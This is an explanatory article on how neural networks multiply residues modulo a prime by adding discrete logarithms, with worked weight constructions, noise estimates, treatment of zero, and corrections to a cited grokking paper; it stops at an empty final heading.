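# How neural networks multiply modulo a prime by adding discrete logarithms

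## Multiplication modulo a prime and the network that has to learn it

Modular multiplication means multiplying two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing the product by a fixed number n, called the modulus. For example, 4 times 5 is 6 modulo 7, because dividing 20 by 7 leaves a remainder of 6. The possible remainders, 0 to n−1, are called residues modulo n. When the modulus is a prime number p, every residue except 0 is a power of one fixed number modulo p, so two nonzero residues can be multiplied by adding their exponents, much as a slide rule multiplies by adding lengths.

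Small neural networks can learn modular multiplication from examples, with no information about exponents. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it runs. They study this task because the complete table of answers fits on a page and a person can write down weights that solve it.

### The task

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) uses a particularly simple version of the set-up. The network receives each of the two residues as a one-hot vector, a list of p numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the residue's position. A middle layer of N hidden units processes the two vectors, and the network outputs p numbers called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's prediction is the answer with the highest logit.

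Each hidden unit has 3p weights: p for the first residue, p for the second, and p that carry its result to the candidates. A one-hot vector contains a single 1, so it selects a single weight, and the network uses the residue only as an index, not as a quantity. For the pair (4, 5), the hidden unit adds the weight for 4 in its first list to the weight for 5 in its second and applies a fixed function to the sum. In the version that Gromov solves exactly, that function is squaring, which makes the network quadratic.

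The full table has p² pairs, and the experimenter trains the network on some of them and tests it on the rest. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, trained on half the multiplication table modulo 97. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, left out zero and trained on 30 percent of the remaining pairs modulo 113 (3,763 of 12,544). A network with enough hidden units can fit its training pairs by memorizing them, so only the held-back pairs can show whether it has learned a rule. But because ab = ba, a held-back pair may be a training pair in reverse order, and a correct answer on it may not be evidence of a rule. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a network that treats its two inputs alike. When it had only memorized its training pairs, it also got their reversed versions right, but it failed on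 pairs it had not seen in either order.

Grokking is generalization that comes suddenly, long after a network has memorized its training examples. Test accuracy stays low while training accuracy is already close to perfect, then climbs steeply, often to 100 percent.

Power, Burda and colleagues introduced the term in *Grokking* (2022). Their main example was division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. The network fitted the training half in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. They made this run an extreme case to show how late generalization can begin, by turning off weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero.

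### Powers of 3 modulo 7

A primitive root modulo p is a number g whose powers run through all the nonzero residues. For example, g = 3 is a primitive root modulo 7. Starting from 3⁰ = 1 and multiplying by 3 modulo 7 each time gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then 1 again. But 2 is not a primitive root modulo 7, because its powers are 1, 2, 4, and then 1 again, so they never reach 3, 5 or 6. Gauss proved that every prime has at least one primitive root.

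The discrete logarithm log_g x is the exponent e for which g^e equals x modulo p. For p = 7 and g = 3 the logarithms are:

| x | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₃ x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The top row lists the residues in log order, that is, in the order 1, g, g², g³ and so on. (Zero does not appear, since no power of 3 is divisible by 7, and a network that has to handle it needs something extra.)

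To multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7, we add their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5. The sum, 9, is 3 modulo 6, and 3³ is 6 modulo 7, which matches 4 × 5 = 20. To divide 4 by 5, we subtract the logarithms instead. The difference, −1, is 5 modulo 6, and 3⁵ is 5 modulo 7. This is correct because 5 × 5 = 25, which is 4 modulo 7.

Exponents are added modulo p−1, here 6, because the powers of 3 return to 1 after six steps, so exponents that differ by 6 give the same residue. It is easy to reduce them modulo 7 by mistake, which would turn the sum 9 into 2 and wrongly give 3² = 2 as the product of 4 and 5. As Doshi and colleagues point out, repeated addition returns to its starting point after p steps, while repeated multiplication by a primitive root returns after p−1.

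Here is the multiplication table modulo 7 with the residues in their usual order.

| × | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **3** | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **4** | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| **5** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| **6** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

There is some pattern in it, but the rows jump about. Now the same table with rows and columns in log order, and each residue's logarithm in brackets:

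| × | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (0)** | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) |
| **3 (1)** | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 1 (0) |
| **2 (2)** | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) |
| **6 (3)** | 6 (3) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) |
| **4 (4)** | 4 (4) | 5 (5) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) |
| **5 (5)** | 5 (5) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 6 (3) | 4 (4) |

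Each row is the row above it, shifted one place to the left. The numbers in brackets are exactly the addition table modulo 6.

The second table is easier than the first for a person, but the two are equivalent for the network because one-hot inputs carry no order. Power and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a network that sees only unrelated symbols cannot distinguish multiplication of nonzero residues modulo p from addition modulo p−1, or division from subtraction. They added that subtraction and division needed about the same amount of training data in their experiments. This is slightly weaker support than it sounds, because they ran both operations modulo 97, whereas division modulo 97 corresponds exactly to subtraction modulo 96.

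In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add modulo 113. It generalized after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Nguyen kept their architecture and training settings but replaced addition with multiplication, and the test loss fall came between 9,000 and 14,000 passes. The similar timing is what one would expect if multiplication modulo 113 is addition modulo 112 with the numbers relabeled, though it does not prove that the two networks run the same algorithm.

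With p around 100 and a separate weight for every residue, the network has room to store what amounts to a table of discrete logarithms. Training has to find this table. For primes with hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to compute discrete logarithms on an ordinary computer, and several cryptographic systems depend on that difficulty, but it doesn't arise for primes this small.

### Adding with waves

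Once multiplication has turned into addition modulo n = p−1, the network still has to perform that addition. Its hidden units can only add up weights and square the sum, so the weights must be chosen to make these operations sufficient.

The weights that work are periodic. For example, a hidden unit's weight for the first input a can be the height at position a of a cosine wave with frequency k, where k is the number of full periods the wave makes over the n numbers 0 to n−1. Its weight for the second input b is then the height at position b of a wave with the same frequency. Such a wave repeats every n steps, so it has the same height at a + b as at the remainder of a + b modulo n, and the network needs no separate step to reduce the sum.

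Adding the two heights does not yet add a and b. Squaring does, in part: the square of a sum contains the product of its two terms, and a product of two cosines splits into a wave in the sum a + b and a wave in the difference a − b. The hidden unit's output therefore contains a wave whose position depends on a + b alone. The output layer repeats the move. Its weights form a wave of frequency k in the candidate answer c, and multiplying by it turns the wave in a + b into one in a + b − c. There are by-products too, such as waves in a − b, but their phases (the points at which they start) differ from one hidden unit to the next, and over many hidden units they largely cancel. A suitable choice of phases, which belongs to the full weight formula, protects the wanted wave from the same fate. What remains is, up to a constant factor,

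score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

where the sum runs over the frequencies k that the hidden units carry. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of n, every cosine equals 1, and all the waves are in phase. For a wrong c the cosines disagree and the sum is smaller, provided that the network has suitable frequencies.

For multiplication, the discrete logarithms take the places of a, b and c, and n is p−1. With p = 7 the product 4 · 5 gives the exponent sum 9, and the frequencies 1, 2 and 3 score the candidates like this:

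| Candidate | Its logarithm | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| **6** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Frequency 2 alone would give 6 and 1 the same score, and frequency 3 alone would leave a three-way tie. Only 6 gets the full score from every frequency.

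There is good evidence that networks add this way. Nanda and colleagues fitted the logits of their transformer with the cosine formula at five frequencies and accounted for 95 percent of the variance. (A transformer multiplies waves in its attention and later layers instead of squaring them, but it arrives at the same sum.) In two-layer networks that add modulo 23, He and colleagues found that each hidden unit's weights settle into a cosine of a single frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same for a generalized form of modular addition. It also reports that the phase of a hidden unit's output wave equals the sum of the phases of its two input waves, which is the relation required to produce the wanted wave.

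He and colleagues also tested the role of squaring. They trained their network with ReLU, which leaves positive inputs alone and sets negative ones to zero, then swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with squaring but dropped to 4.1 percent with the identity function and 3.6 percent with cubing, no better than guessing among 23 answers. They conclude that the learned solution relies on the even part of the function, the part that gives the same value for x and −x, and that squaring is the simplest case of it.

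Gromov wrote down exact weights for addition modulo p and for every task that becomes addition modulo p after an invertible relabelling. He reported that his network also learned multiplication, but he had no formula for those weights. Taking discrete logarithms turns multiplication into addition modulo p−1, so waves of period p do not fit it. A year later, Doshi and colleagues, including Gromov, gave a formula for these weights by reordering the residues according to their logarithms.

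Number theorists have long had a name for waves in the discrete logarithm. A multiplicative character is a function χ on the nonzero residues, with complex numbers as values, for which χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b). Modulo a prime p there are exactly p−1 of them, one for each frequency k from 0 to p−2:

χₖ(x) = e^(2πik·log_g x/(p−1)).

The value is a point on the unit circle, and its real part is the cosine wave of frequency k at position log_g x. The rule χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b) restates that logarithms add, since multiplying two points on the unit circle adds their angles. For p = 7 and k = 3, the character takes only the values 1 and −1. In log order they alternate as 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1. In the usual order of the residues they are 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, which is hard to recognize as a wave.

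Written with characters, the cosine formula tests whether c = ab. The term for frequency k is the real part of χₖ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the residue that gives 1 when multiplied by c. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes characters as identity detectors. The real part of a character reaches its maximum when the argument is 1, and abc⁻¹ is 1 exactly when c = ab. Some characters also reach the maximum at other arguments. Modulo 7, χ₂ equals 1 at both 1 and 6, which is why two candidates had the maximum value in the column for k = 2.

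## Writing down the weights for nonzero numbers

The formula for addition that Gromov published in January 2023 does not need a prime modulus, so it also works modulo p−1. The only change needed for multiplication modulo p is to relabel the nonzero residues by their discrete logarithms.

Doshi, He, Das and Gromov wrote down these weights in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, released in June 2024 and listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR as *On Learning Modular Polynomials*. The paper gives weights for any product of powers n₁^a · n₂^b modulo p, and ordinary multiplication is the case a = b = 1. Zero has no logarithm, so they added a separate hidden unit for it. From here on, the inputs are nonzero, and N counts only the hidden units that handle them.

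### The recipe

1. Choose a primitive root g modulo p.
2. Tabulate log_g x for every x from 1 to p−1.
3. Give each hidden unit a frequency k, so that the frequencies 0 to p−2 all occur about equally often. Also give it two phases, φ and ψ, drawn at random from the full circle and independently of each other.
4. Fill in the hidden unit's three lists of weights:

first input, residue x: A · cos(2πk · a · log_g x/(p−1) + φ)

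second input, residue x: A · cos(2πk · b · log_g x/(p−1) + ψ)

output, candidate q: A · cos(2πk · log_g q/(p−1) + φ + ψ)

The constant A is (2/N)^(1/3), which makes the correct logit equal 1. The phases φ and ψ are arbitrary, but the output phase must be φ + ψ.

Step 1 works with any primitive root. Modulo 7, for example, 5 is also a primitive root, and because 5 = 3⁵, a logarithm to base 3 is five times the logarithm to base 5 (modulo 6). A wave of frequency 1 in one base is therefore a wave of frequency 5 in the other. Changing g shuffles the frequencies among the hidden units, but the recipe uses all frequencies equally, so it still produces the same kind of network.

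### What squaring produces

For one hidden unit and one pair of inputs, write X and Y for the angles inside its two input cosines and Z for the angle inside its output cosine. Leaving A aside for now, the hidden unit computes

(cos X + cos Y)² = 1 + ½ cos 2X + ½ cos 2Y + cos(X + Y) + cos(X − Y).

The first three terms come from the squares of the two cosines, and the last two from the product 2 cos X cos Y. The output layer multiplies the sum by cos Z. The constant term becomes one wave and each of the four cosines splits into two, which makes nine waves in total.

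| Wave | Height | Random phase left in it |
|---|---|---|
| cos Z | 1 | φ + ψ |
| cos(2X − Z) | ¼ | φ − ψ |
| cos(2X + Z) | ¼ | 3φ + ψ |
| cos(2Y − Z) | ¼ | ψ − φ |
| cos(2Y + Z) | ¼ | φ + 3ψ |
| **cos(X + Y − Z)** | **½** | **none** |
| cos(X + Y + Z) | ½ | 2φ + 2ψ |
| cos(X − Y − Z) | ½ | −2ψ |
| cos(X − Y + Z) | ½ | 2φ |

X contains φ, Y contains ψ and Z contains φ + ψ, so the phases drop out of X + Y − Z and out of nothing else. This is why the output phase must be the sum of the other two. The angle that remains is 2πkd/(p−1), where

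d = a · log_g n₁ + b · log_g n₂ − log_g q.

The candidate q is the right answer exactly when d is a multiple of p−1.

Each of the nine waves carries the factor A three times, once for each weight involved, and A³ is 2/N. Adding up the N hidden units gives

logit(q) = (1/N) Σ cos(2πkd/(p−1)) + leftover waves.

The first part is an average of cosines over the frequencies. When d is a multiple of p−1, every cosine is 1, and so is the average. Otherwise the angles for k = 0, 1, ..., p−2 are evenly spaced around the circle (for some d, they go around more than once), so their cosines cancel and the average is 0. Apart from the leftover waves, the network gives a logit of 1 to the right answer and 0 to every other candidate.

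The formulas here differ from those printed in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* in three places, where the paper has errors. The paper gives the constant for multiplication an exponent of −1/3, but its own derivation needs +1/3. Its general formula for addition has the right sign. The wrong sign also appears in the addition weights in *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023), so the group may have carried it over from there. The wrong sign makes every logit N²/4 times too large. This does not change which nonzero candidate scores highest, but it would spoil the fit to targets of 1 and 0, and it matters once the extra hidden unit for zero adds a logit of fixed size. The other two errors are in the expansion, where one wave has the denominator p instead of p−1, and the wave cos(X − Y − Z) has −2φ instead of −2ψ. Neither affects the conclusion, because both waves keep a random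 phase.

### 4 × 5 modulo 7

Random phases would leave a lot of interference in such a small example, so we choose phases that cancel exactly. We use six hidden units for each frequency, numbered r = 0 to 5, with φ = 60° · r and ψ = 240° · r. Every combination of phases in the table above then runs through evenly spaced angles as r increases, so the eight unwanted waves each add up to zero.

For frequency 1, one step in the logarithm is 60°. The logarithm of 4 is 4, or 240°, and the logarithm of 5 is 5, or 300°. Here is what the six hidden units compute, with A left out, and their output weights for the candidates 6 (logarithm 3) and 1 (logarithm 0).

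| r | cos X | cos Y | Sum | Square | Output weight for 6 | Output weight for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the squares by the output weights and adding the products gives 3 for candidate 6, which is the right answer, and −3 for candidate 1. Candidates 2 and 4 get 1.5, and candidates 3 and 5 get −1.5. These values follow a cosine wave with amplitude 3 that peaks at 6, so no interference remains.

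The logits for candidates 2 and 4 are still too close to the logit for candidate 6, so we need the other frequencies to separate them. Using all six frequencies takes 36 hidden units. Each frequency contributes 3 to candidate 6, so its total is 18. For candidate 2, whose logarithm is one step away from the right one, the contributions are 3, 1.5, −1.5, −3, −1.5 and 1.5, which add up to 0. The totals for the remaining candidates are also 0. With N = 36, A³ is 1/18, so the logits are exactly 1 for candidate 6 and 0 for all the others.

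### Random phases and the width of the network

With random phases, the unwanted waves cancel only approximately. Doshi and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper that the error is of order 1/√N, where N is the number of hidden units. The table of nine waves also gives the constant factor in this error.

A cosine of height h with a random phase averages 0, and its square averages h²/2. One of the eight unwanted waves has height 1, four have height ¼ and three have height ½. The squares of these heights add up to 1 + ¼ + ¾ = 2, so the unwanted part of one hidden unit's output has a variance of 1. (The waves with phases φ − ψ and ψ − φ are not independent, but this changes the variance by at most 1/16.) The hidden units have independent phases, so for N of them the variance is N and the standard deviation is √N. Multiplying by A³ = 2/N gives a standard deviation of 2/√N in each logit.

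At N = 500 the noise in each logit has a standard deviation of about 0.09, while the correct logit is 1. The answer is wrong only if a wrong candidate's logit exceeds the correct one. Both logits are noisy, so their difference has a standard deviation √2 times larger, or about 0.13. For a wrong candidate to exceed the correct logit, the noise would have to reach nearly eight standard deviations, which practically never happens.

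Much smaller networks would be enough. If the noise is normally distributed, the results for all 96 × 96 = 9,216 nonzero products modulo 97 should be as follows.

| Hidden units (N) | Per frequency | Noise in each logit | Expected wrong products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1 | 0.20 | about 130 |
| 192 | 2 | 0.14 | fewer than 1 |
| 288 | 3 | 0.12 | about 0.001 |
| 480 | 5 | 0.09 | practically 0 |

These widths are multiples of 96, so every frequency occurs equally often. At N = 500, 20 frequencies would occur once more than the rest, and the average cosine for a wrong candidate could differ from 0 by up to 0.04, which is less than the noise.

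We can check this estimate against measurements for addition, where the expansion is the same. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* reports the accuracy of random-phase weights for addition modulo 23, taking the best of ten random draws at each width: 84.5 percent with 32 hidden units, 99.4 percent with 64 and 100 percent with 128. The normal approximation predicts about 79 percent and 97 percent for the first two widths, and less than one wrong sum in the whole table for the third. The measured values should be somewhat higher because they come from the best of ten draws and because the approximation is a little pessimistic. For the right answer, a hidden unit's contribution before scaling averages ½ and ranges from −½ to 4, so the correct logit is less likely to be very low than it would be under a normal distribution.

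The width needed to overcome the noise grows slowly with the prime. A larger p means more wrong candidates, but the chance that any given one scores higher than the right answer falls exponentially with N. About 16 · ln p hidden units are enough to get most products right, and about 48 · ln p are enough for the whole table (roughly 70 and 220 for p = 97). For primes above 600 or so, covering all the frequencies takes more units than overcoming the noise. Frequencies k and p−1−k have the same cosines up to the sign of the phase, so a full set consists of about p/2 different waves, and each needs at least one hidden unit. Networks can work with fewer frequencies, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) estimates that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus if the frequencies are chosen at random.

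Squaring is the most convenient function for this calculation, but the weights also work with others. Gromov found that his addition weights also reach 100 percent accuracy with ReLU at a larger width, though he had no proof. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves for addition that, with ReLU and independent random phases, the probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the width grows. The result holds for an odd prime modulus and any nonzero frequencies. It does not carry over directly to multiplication, because p−1 is even for every prime above 2, and some frequencies then cannot distinguish all candidates. Using a full set of frequencies solves this problem.

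The variance calculation also shows that a ReLU network with random phases needs a little over three times as many hidden units as a squaring network for the same accuracy. Applying ReLU to cos X + cos Y produces the wave cos(X + Y) with amplitude 8/(3π²), or about 0.27, while squaring produces it with amplitude 1. ReLU also produces less noise, but the reduction in noise is smaller than the reduction in the wave. After the correct logit is rescaled to 1, the variance of the noise is about 13/N for ReLU and 4/N for squaring.

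Random phases are easy to write down, but they use more hidden units than necessary. The six phase pairs from the example cancel the unwanted waves for any prime. Using all six for each of about (p−1)/2 different frequencies takes about 3(p−1) hidden units. Training also seems to find good phases. Gromov's trained networks reached perfect accuracy on addition at a smaller width than his random-phase weights did, and he attributed this to the optimizer adjusting individual phases.

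The formula is also, in a sense, the best possible one for a quadratic network. Morwani and colleagues proved a theorem about networks that add modulo an odd prime p in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), and *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates it. The theorem covers networks that maximize the margin, which is the smallest lead of a correct logit over its closest rival, for weights of a given overall size. If such a network has at least 4(p−1) hidden units, each unit must have cosines of a single frequency and equal height in all three lists, and its output phase must be the sum of its input phases. Every frequency from 1 to (p−1)/2 must also occur in the network. A width of 4(p−1) allows eight hidden units per frequency. For multiplication, the logarithms add modulo p−1, which is even, so the theorem does not apply directly, but the algebra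 that makes the phases cancel is the same.

### Division and other exponents

Setting b = −1 divides n₁ by n₂, because the logarithm of the second input then enters with a minus sign. The rest of the recipe stays the same. For 4 ÷ 5 modulo 7, the same six hidden units of frequency 1 have the squares 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 4. Candidate 5, the right answer, has the output weights 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, so it gets −0.5 − 0.5 + 4 = 3, the maximum.

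The hidden layer does not need to change for division. Squaring produces a wave in X + Y and another in X − Y, and in multiplication the second has to cancel. If the output phase is φ − ψ instead of φ + ψ, the phases drop out of X − Y − Z, and the wave in X + Y becomes part of the noise. With random phases, a single hidden layer can therefore serve two output layers, one for products and one for quotients. The operation depends on how the output phase relates to the two input phases, so a hidden unit's input weights alone do not reveal which one the network performs.

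The exponents a and b, like logarithms, matter only modulo p−1. Adding p−1 to either one turns every angle in that list by a whole number of full circles, which leaves the weights unchanged. Dividing by n₂ is therefore the same as multiplying by n₂^(p−2). For example, 5⁻¹ and 5⁵ are both 3 modulo 7. An exponent of p−1 gives the same weights as an exponent of 0, so the corresponding input drops out of the product. This agrees with Fermat's little theorem, by which x^(p−1) is 1 modulo p for every nonzero x.

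The difference between p and p−1 also affects a more general claim. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* conjectures that networks learn tasks of the form h(g₁(n₁) + g₂(n₂)) modulo p, and it includes multiplication among them, with logarithms for g₁ and g₂ and powers of g for h. This is right only if the sum of the logarithms is not reduced modulo p before h is applied. Otherwise 4 × 5 would come out as 2 modulo 7 instead of 6.

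With exponents other than 1 and −1, the three lists of one hidden unit no longer share a frequency. For n₁² · n₂, a hidden unit with frequency k has a wave of frequency 2k in its first list and waves of frequency k in the other two. The wave in the first list is sometimes flat. For p = 7 and k = 3, it has frequency 6, which is the same as frequency 0, so the weights in that list are equal for all residues. No information is lost, because a wave of frequency 3 only distinguishes even logarithms from odd ones, and the logarithm of a square is always even.

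To multiply S numbers, the hidden units have to raise their input to the power S, because the wanted wave comes from the product of S cosines. The number of unwanted waves grows quickly with S, and so does the noise. For three factors the variance is about 25/N, compared with 4/N for two, so the same accuracy takes roughly six times the width. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* reports a similar rise for sums modulo 23, which have the same expansion. Among the widths tested, all powers of 2, the smallest at which the best of ten draws reached 100 percent accuracy were 128 for two terms, 1,024 for three, 4,096 for four and 65,536 for five. With six terms, 131,072 hidden units reached only 97.1 percent.

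*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) proves a version of the margin theorem for sums of m numbers, with a required width of 2^(2m−1) · (p−1)/2. This width is again 4(p−1) for two numbers and quadruples with each additional number, although the paper notes that the bound may not be the tightest possible.

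## What to do about zero

The recipe for the weights covers (p−1)² of the p² pairs in the multiplication table. The remaining pairs contain a zero, which has no discrete logarithm because no power of g is 0 modulo p. Nor can we just assign it one. Zero times any b is zero, so log 0 + log b would have to equal log 0 for every b, and then every b would have the logarithm 0. (A slide rule has no mark for zero either.)

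Characters have the same problem at zero. Setting a = 0 in the rule χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b) gives χ(0) = χ(0)χ(b) for every b. Unless χ(b) is always 1, χ(0) must be 0, and number theorists define it that way. This convention is half of the solution for the network.

### How often the answer is zero

The product is 0 for the p pairs with a = 0 and the p pairs with b = 0. The pair (0, 0) is in both groups, so 2p−1 pairs give 0. Any other answer c comes from p−1 pairs, because each nonzero a has one partner b that gives c. For p = 97, 193 of the 9,409 pairs give 0, and 96 pairs give each of the other answers.

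Zero is therefore about twice as common as any other answer, but it accounts for only 2 percent of the table. A network that multiplies all nonzero residues correctly and gets every zero wrong is still 97.9 percent accurate, so the mistake is easy to overlook.

### One extra hidden unit

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* adds one hidden unit for zero, the zero unit. In both its input lists and its output list, the weight is 1 at residue 0 and 0 at every other residue. The periodic hidden units have weight 0 at residue 0 in all three lists, which matches the convention χ(0) = 0.

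(The paper has a misprint here. It sets the weights from the zero unit to the nonzero candidates to 0 twice, and never mentions the weights from the periodic units to candidate 0, which also have to be 0.)

The zero unit squares the number of zeros among the inputs. With N = 500 periodic hidden units, the logits are as follows.

| Inputs | Zero unit | Logit for 0 | Logits for the other candidates |
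|---|---|---|---|
| No zero | (0 + 0)² | 0 | 1 for the right answer, 0 for the rest, with noise of 0.09 |
| One zero | (1 + 0)² | 1 | 0, with noise of 0.04 |
| Two zeros | (1 + 1)² | 4 | exactly 0 |

Doshi and colleagues give the logit for 0 as 1 whether one or both factors are 0, but for 0 × 0 it is 4. The prediction is still correct, and the only effect is a worse fit to the target of 1 for that one pair.

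The case with one zero needs a closer look, because half of the periodic input is still there. Suppose the first input is 0. A periodic hidden unit then receives only cos Y from the second input, and squaring gives ½ + ½ cos 2Y. Multiplying by the output weight cos Z produces three waves:

½ cos Z + ¼ cos(2Y − Z) + ¼ cos(2Y + Z).

The first input's phase φ now appears only in Z, so nothing can cancel it. All three waves keep a random phase, and no candidate gets a systematic advantage.

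The remaining noise is smaller than for nonzero inputs. The variance from one hidden unit is 3/16 instead of 1, which gives each logit a standard deviation of 0.87/√N instead of 2/√N. The logit for 0 has no noise because the periodic units do not contribute to it. At N = 500, it is about 26 standard deviations above the average of the other logits. Even with 96 periodic hidden units, too few to get all the nonzero products modulo 97 right, the gap is still 11 standard deviations.

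With the six evenly spaced phase pairs from the example 4 × 5 modulo 7, the noise disappears. For 0 × 5, the hidden units of frequency 1 receive only the values of cos Y, whose squares are 0.25, 1, 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 0.25. The output weights for candidate 6 are −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The sum of the squares multiplied by their weights is exactly 0, and the same is true for every other nonzero candidate and every other frequency.

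### Why the scale of the periodic weights matters

The constant A scales the correct logit and the noise by the same factor, so it does not affect the predictions for nonzero inputs. When one input is zero, the logit for 0 is 1 for any A, while the noise in the other logits grows with A³.

The wrong exponent printed in the paper would raise the standard deviation of the noise at N = 500 from 0.04 to about 2,400, and the highest of the 96 noisy logits would practically always be far above 1. The network would then give wrong answers for all 192 pairs with exactly one zero. It would still get 0 × 0 right, because no periodic hidden unit is active there, and it would get the nonzero products right, so its accuracy would be 98.0 percent.

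At N = 500 and p = 97, the periodic part of the logits could be about six times too large before mistakes became likely. Making it too small does not harm the predictions.

The calculations in the paper probably used the right constant. Doshi and colleagues also built larger networks from these weights to compute polynomials such as 2n₁⁴n₂ + n₁²n₂² + 3n₁n₂³. They tested six polynomials, three modulo 97 and three modulo 23, on all p² pairs of inputs, and reported 100 percent accuracy on each. Every term in these polynomials contains both inputs, so when either input is 0, the parts of the network that multiply must output 0 for every term. With the wrong constant, the networks would have failed on about 8 percent of the pairs modulo 23.

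These larger networks also make the 4 harmless. A softmax function, which turns logits into shares that add up to 1, sits between the multiplying parts and the part that adds the terms. Doshi and colleagues made the softmax so steep that a lead of 1 gives the largest logit practically the whole share, so a lead of 4 makes no visible difference.

### Other ways to handle zero

The simplest alternative is to leave zero out, as Nguyen did. For p = 113, this removes 225 of the 12,769 pairs and leaves 112². This is reasonable for a study of discrete logarithms, but the network learns nothing about zero.

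If zero stays in, the logit for 0 can be exactly 1 in both zero cases. Write [a ≠ 0] for the number that is 1 if a is nonzero and 0 otherwise. The product is zero unless both inputs are nonzero, so

[ab = 0] = 1 − [a ≠ 0][b ≠ 0].

With z = [a = 0] and w = [b = 0], the right-hand side becomes z + w − zw. The zero unit instead computes (z + w)², which equals z + w + 2zw because z and w are each 0 or 1. It adds the overlap zw twice instead of subtracting it once, so it gives 4 rather than 1 when a and b are both 0.

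A quadratic network can compute the correct expression with two hidden units, because

z + w − zw = ¼(z + w)² + ¾(z − w)².

The first is the old zero unit with an output weight of ¼. The second has input weights 1 and −1 for zero and an output weight of ¾.

Another option is to make 0 the default answer by giving candidate 0 a constant logit of ½. When both inputs are nonzero, the right answer has a higher logit, about 1. When an input is 0, all the other logits are close to 0, so the network answers 0. The ½ can come from a constant added to the output, or from a hidden unit with a weight of ½ for every residue in both input lists and an output weight of ½ for candidate 0. This option reduces the margin, but at N = 500 the right answer to a nonzero product is still between five and six standard deviations above the default, which is enough.

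Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) describe a geometric version of this idea in *Emergence in non-neural models*. They place each nonzero residue on the unit circle in the complex plane, at an angle proportional to its discrete logarithm, and place zero at the center. Multiplying two points on the circle adds their angles, and multiplying any point by the center gives the center, so multiplication by zero needs no special rule. But the center is equally far from every point on the circle, so the decoder can't get an answer by comparing the result with the nonzero candidates and needs a separate rule that returns 0 for the center.

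These remedies all predict 0 correctly, but they give it different logits.

| Remedy | No zero | One zero | Two zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| One zero unit | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A separate zero unit for each input | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two hidden units with output weights ¼ and ¾ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Default answer | ½ | ½ | ½ |

### Division

In division, zero can be the numerator but not the denominator. Dividing 0 by any nonzero b gives 0. Dividing 5 by 0 would require a number that gives 5 when multiplied by 0, and no such number exists. Dividing 0 by 0 has no single answer, because every number gives 0 when multiplied by 0. Excluding zero denominators leaves p(p−1) pairs, the number that Mallinar and colleagues used. For p = 97, this is 9,312 pairs.

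Excluding zero denominators also makes every answer equally common. Each answer, including zero, comes from p−1 pairs, one for each denominator. Two zeros never occur together, so a single zero unit produces only the correct values 0 and 1, and it needs a weight only for a zero numerator. During training, the data provide no gradient for the zero-denominator weights, and weight decay shrinks them toward 0.

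Some tasks that share their periodic weights differ only at zero. Division by n₂ is undefined when n₂ = 0, while the product n₁ · n₂^(p−2) is defined for all p² pairs and is 0 when n₂ = 0. The exponents 0 and p−1 also give different results only at zero, since 0^(p−1) is 0 and 0⁰ is 1 by the usual convention.

### Zero in trained models

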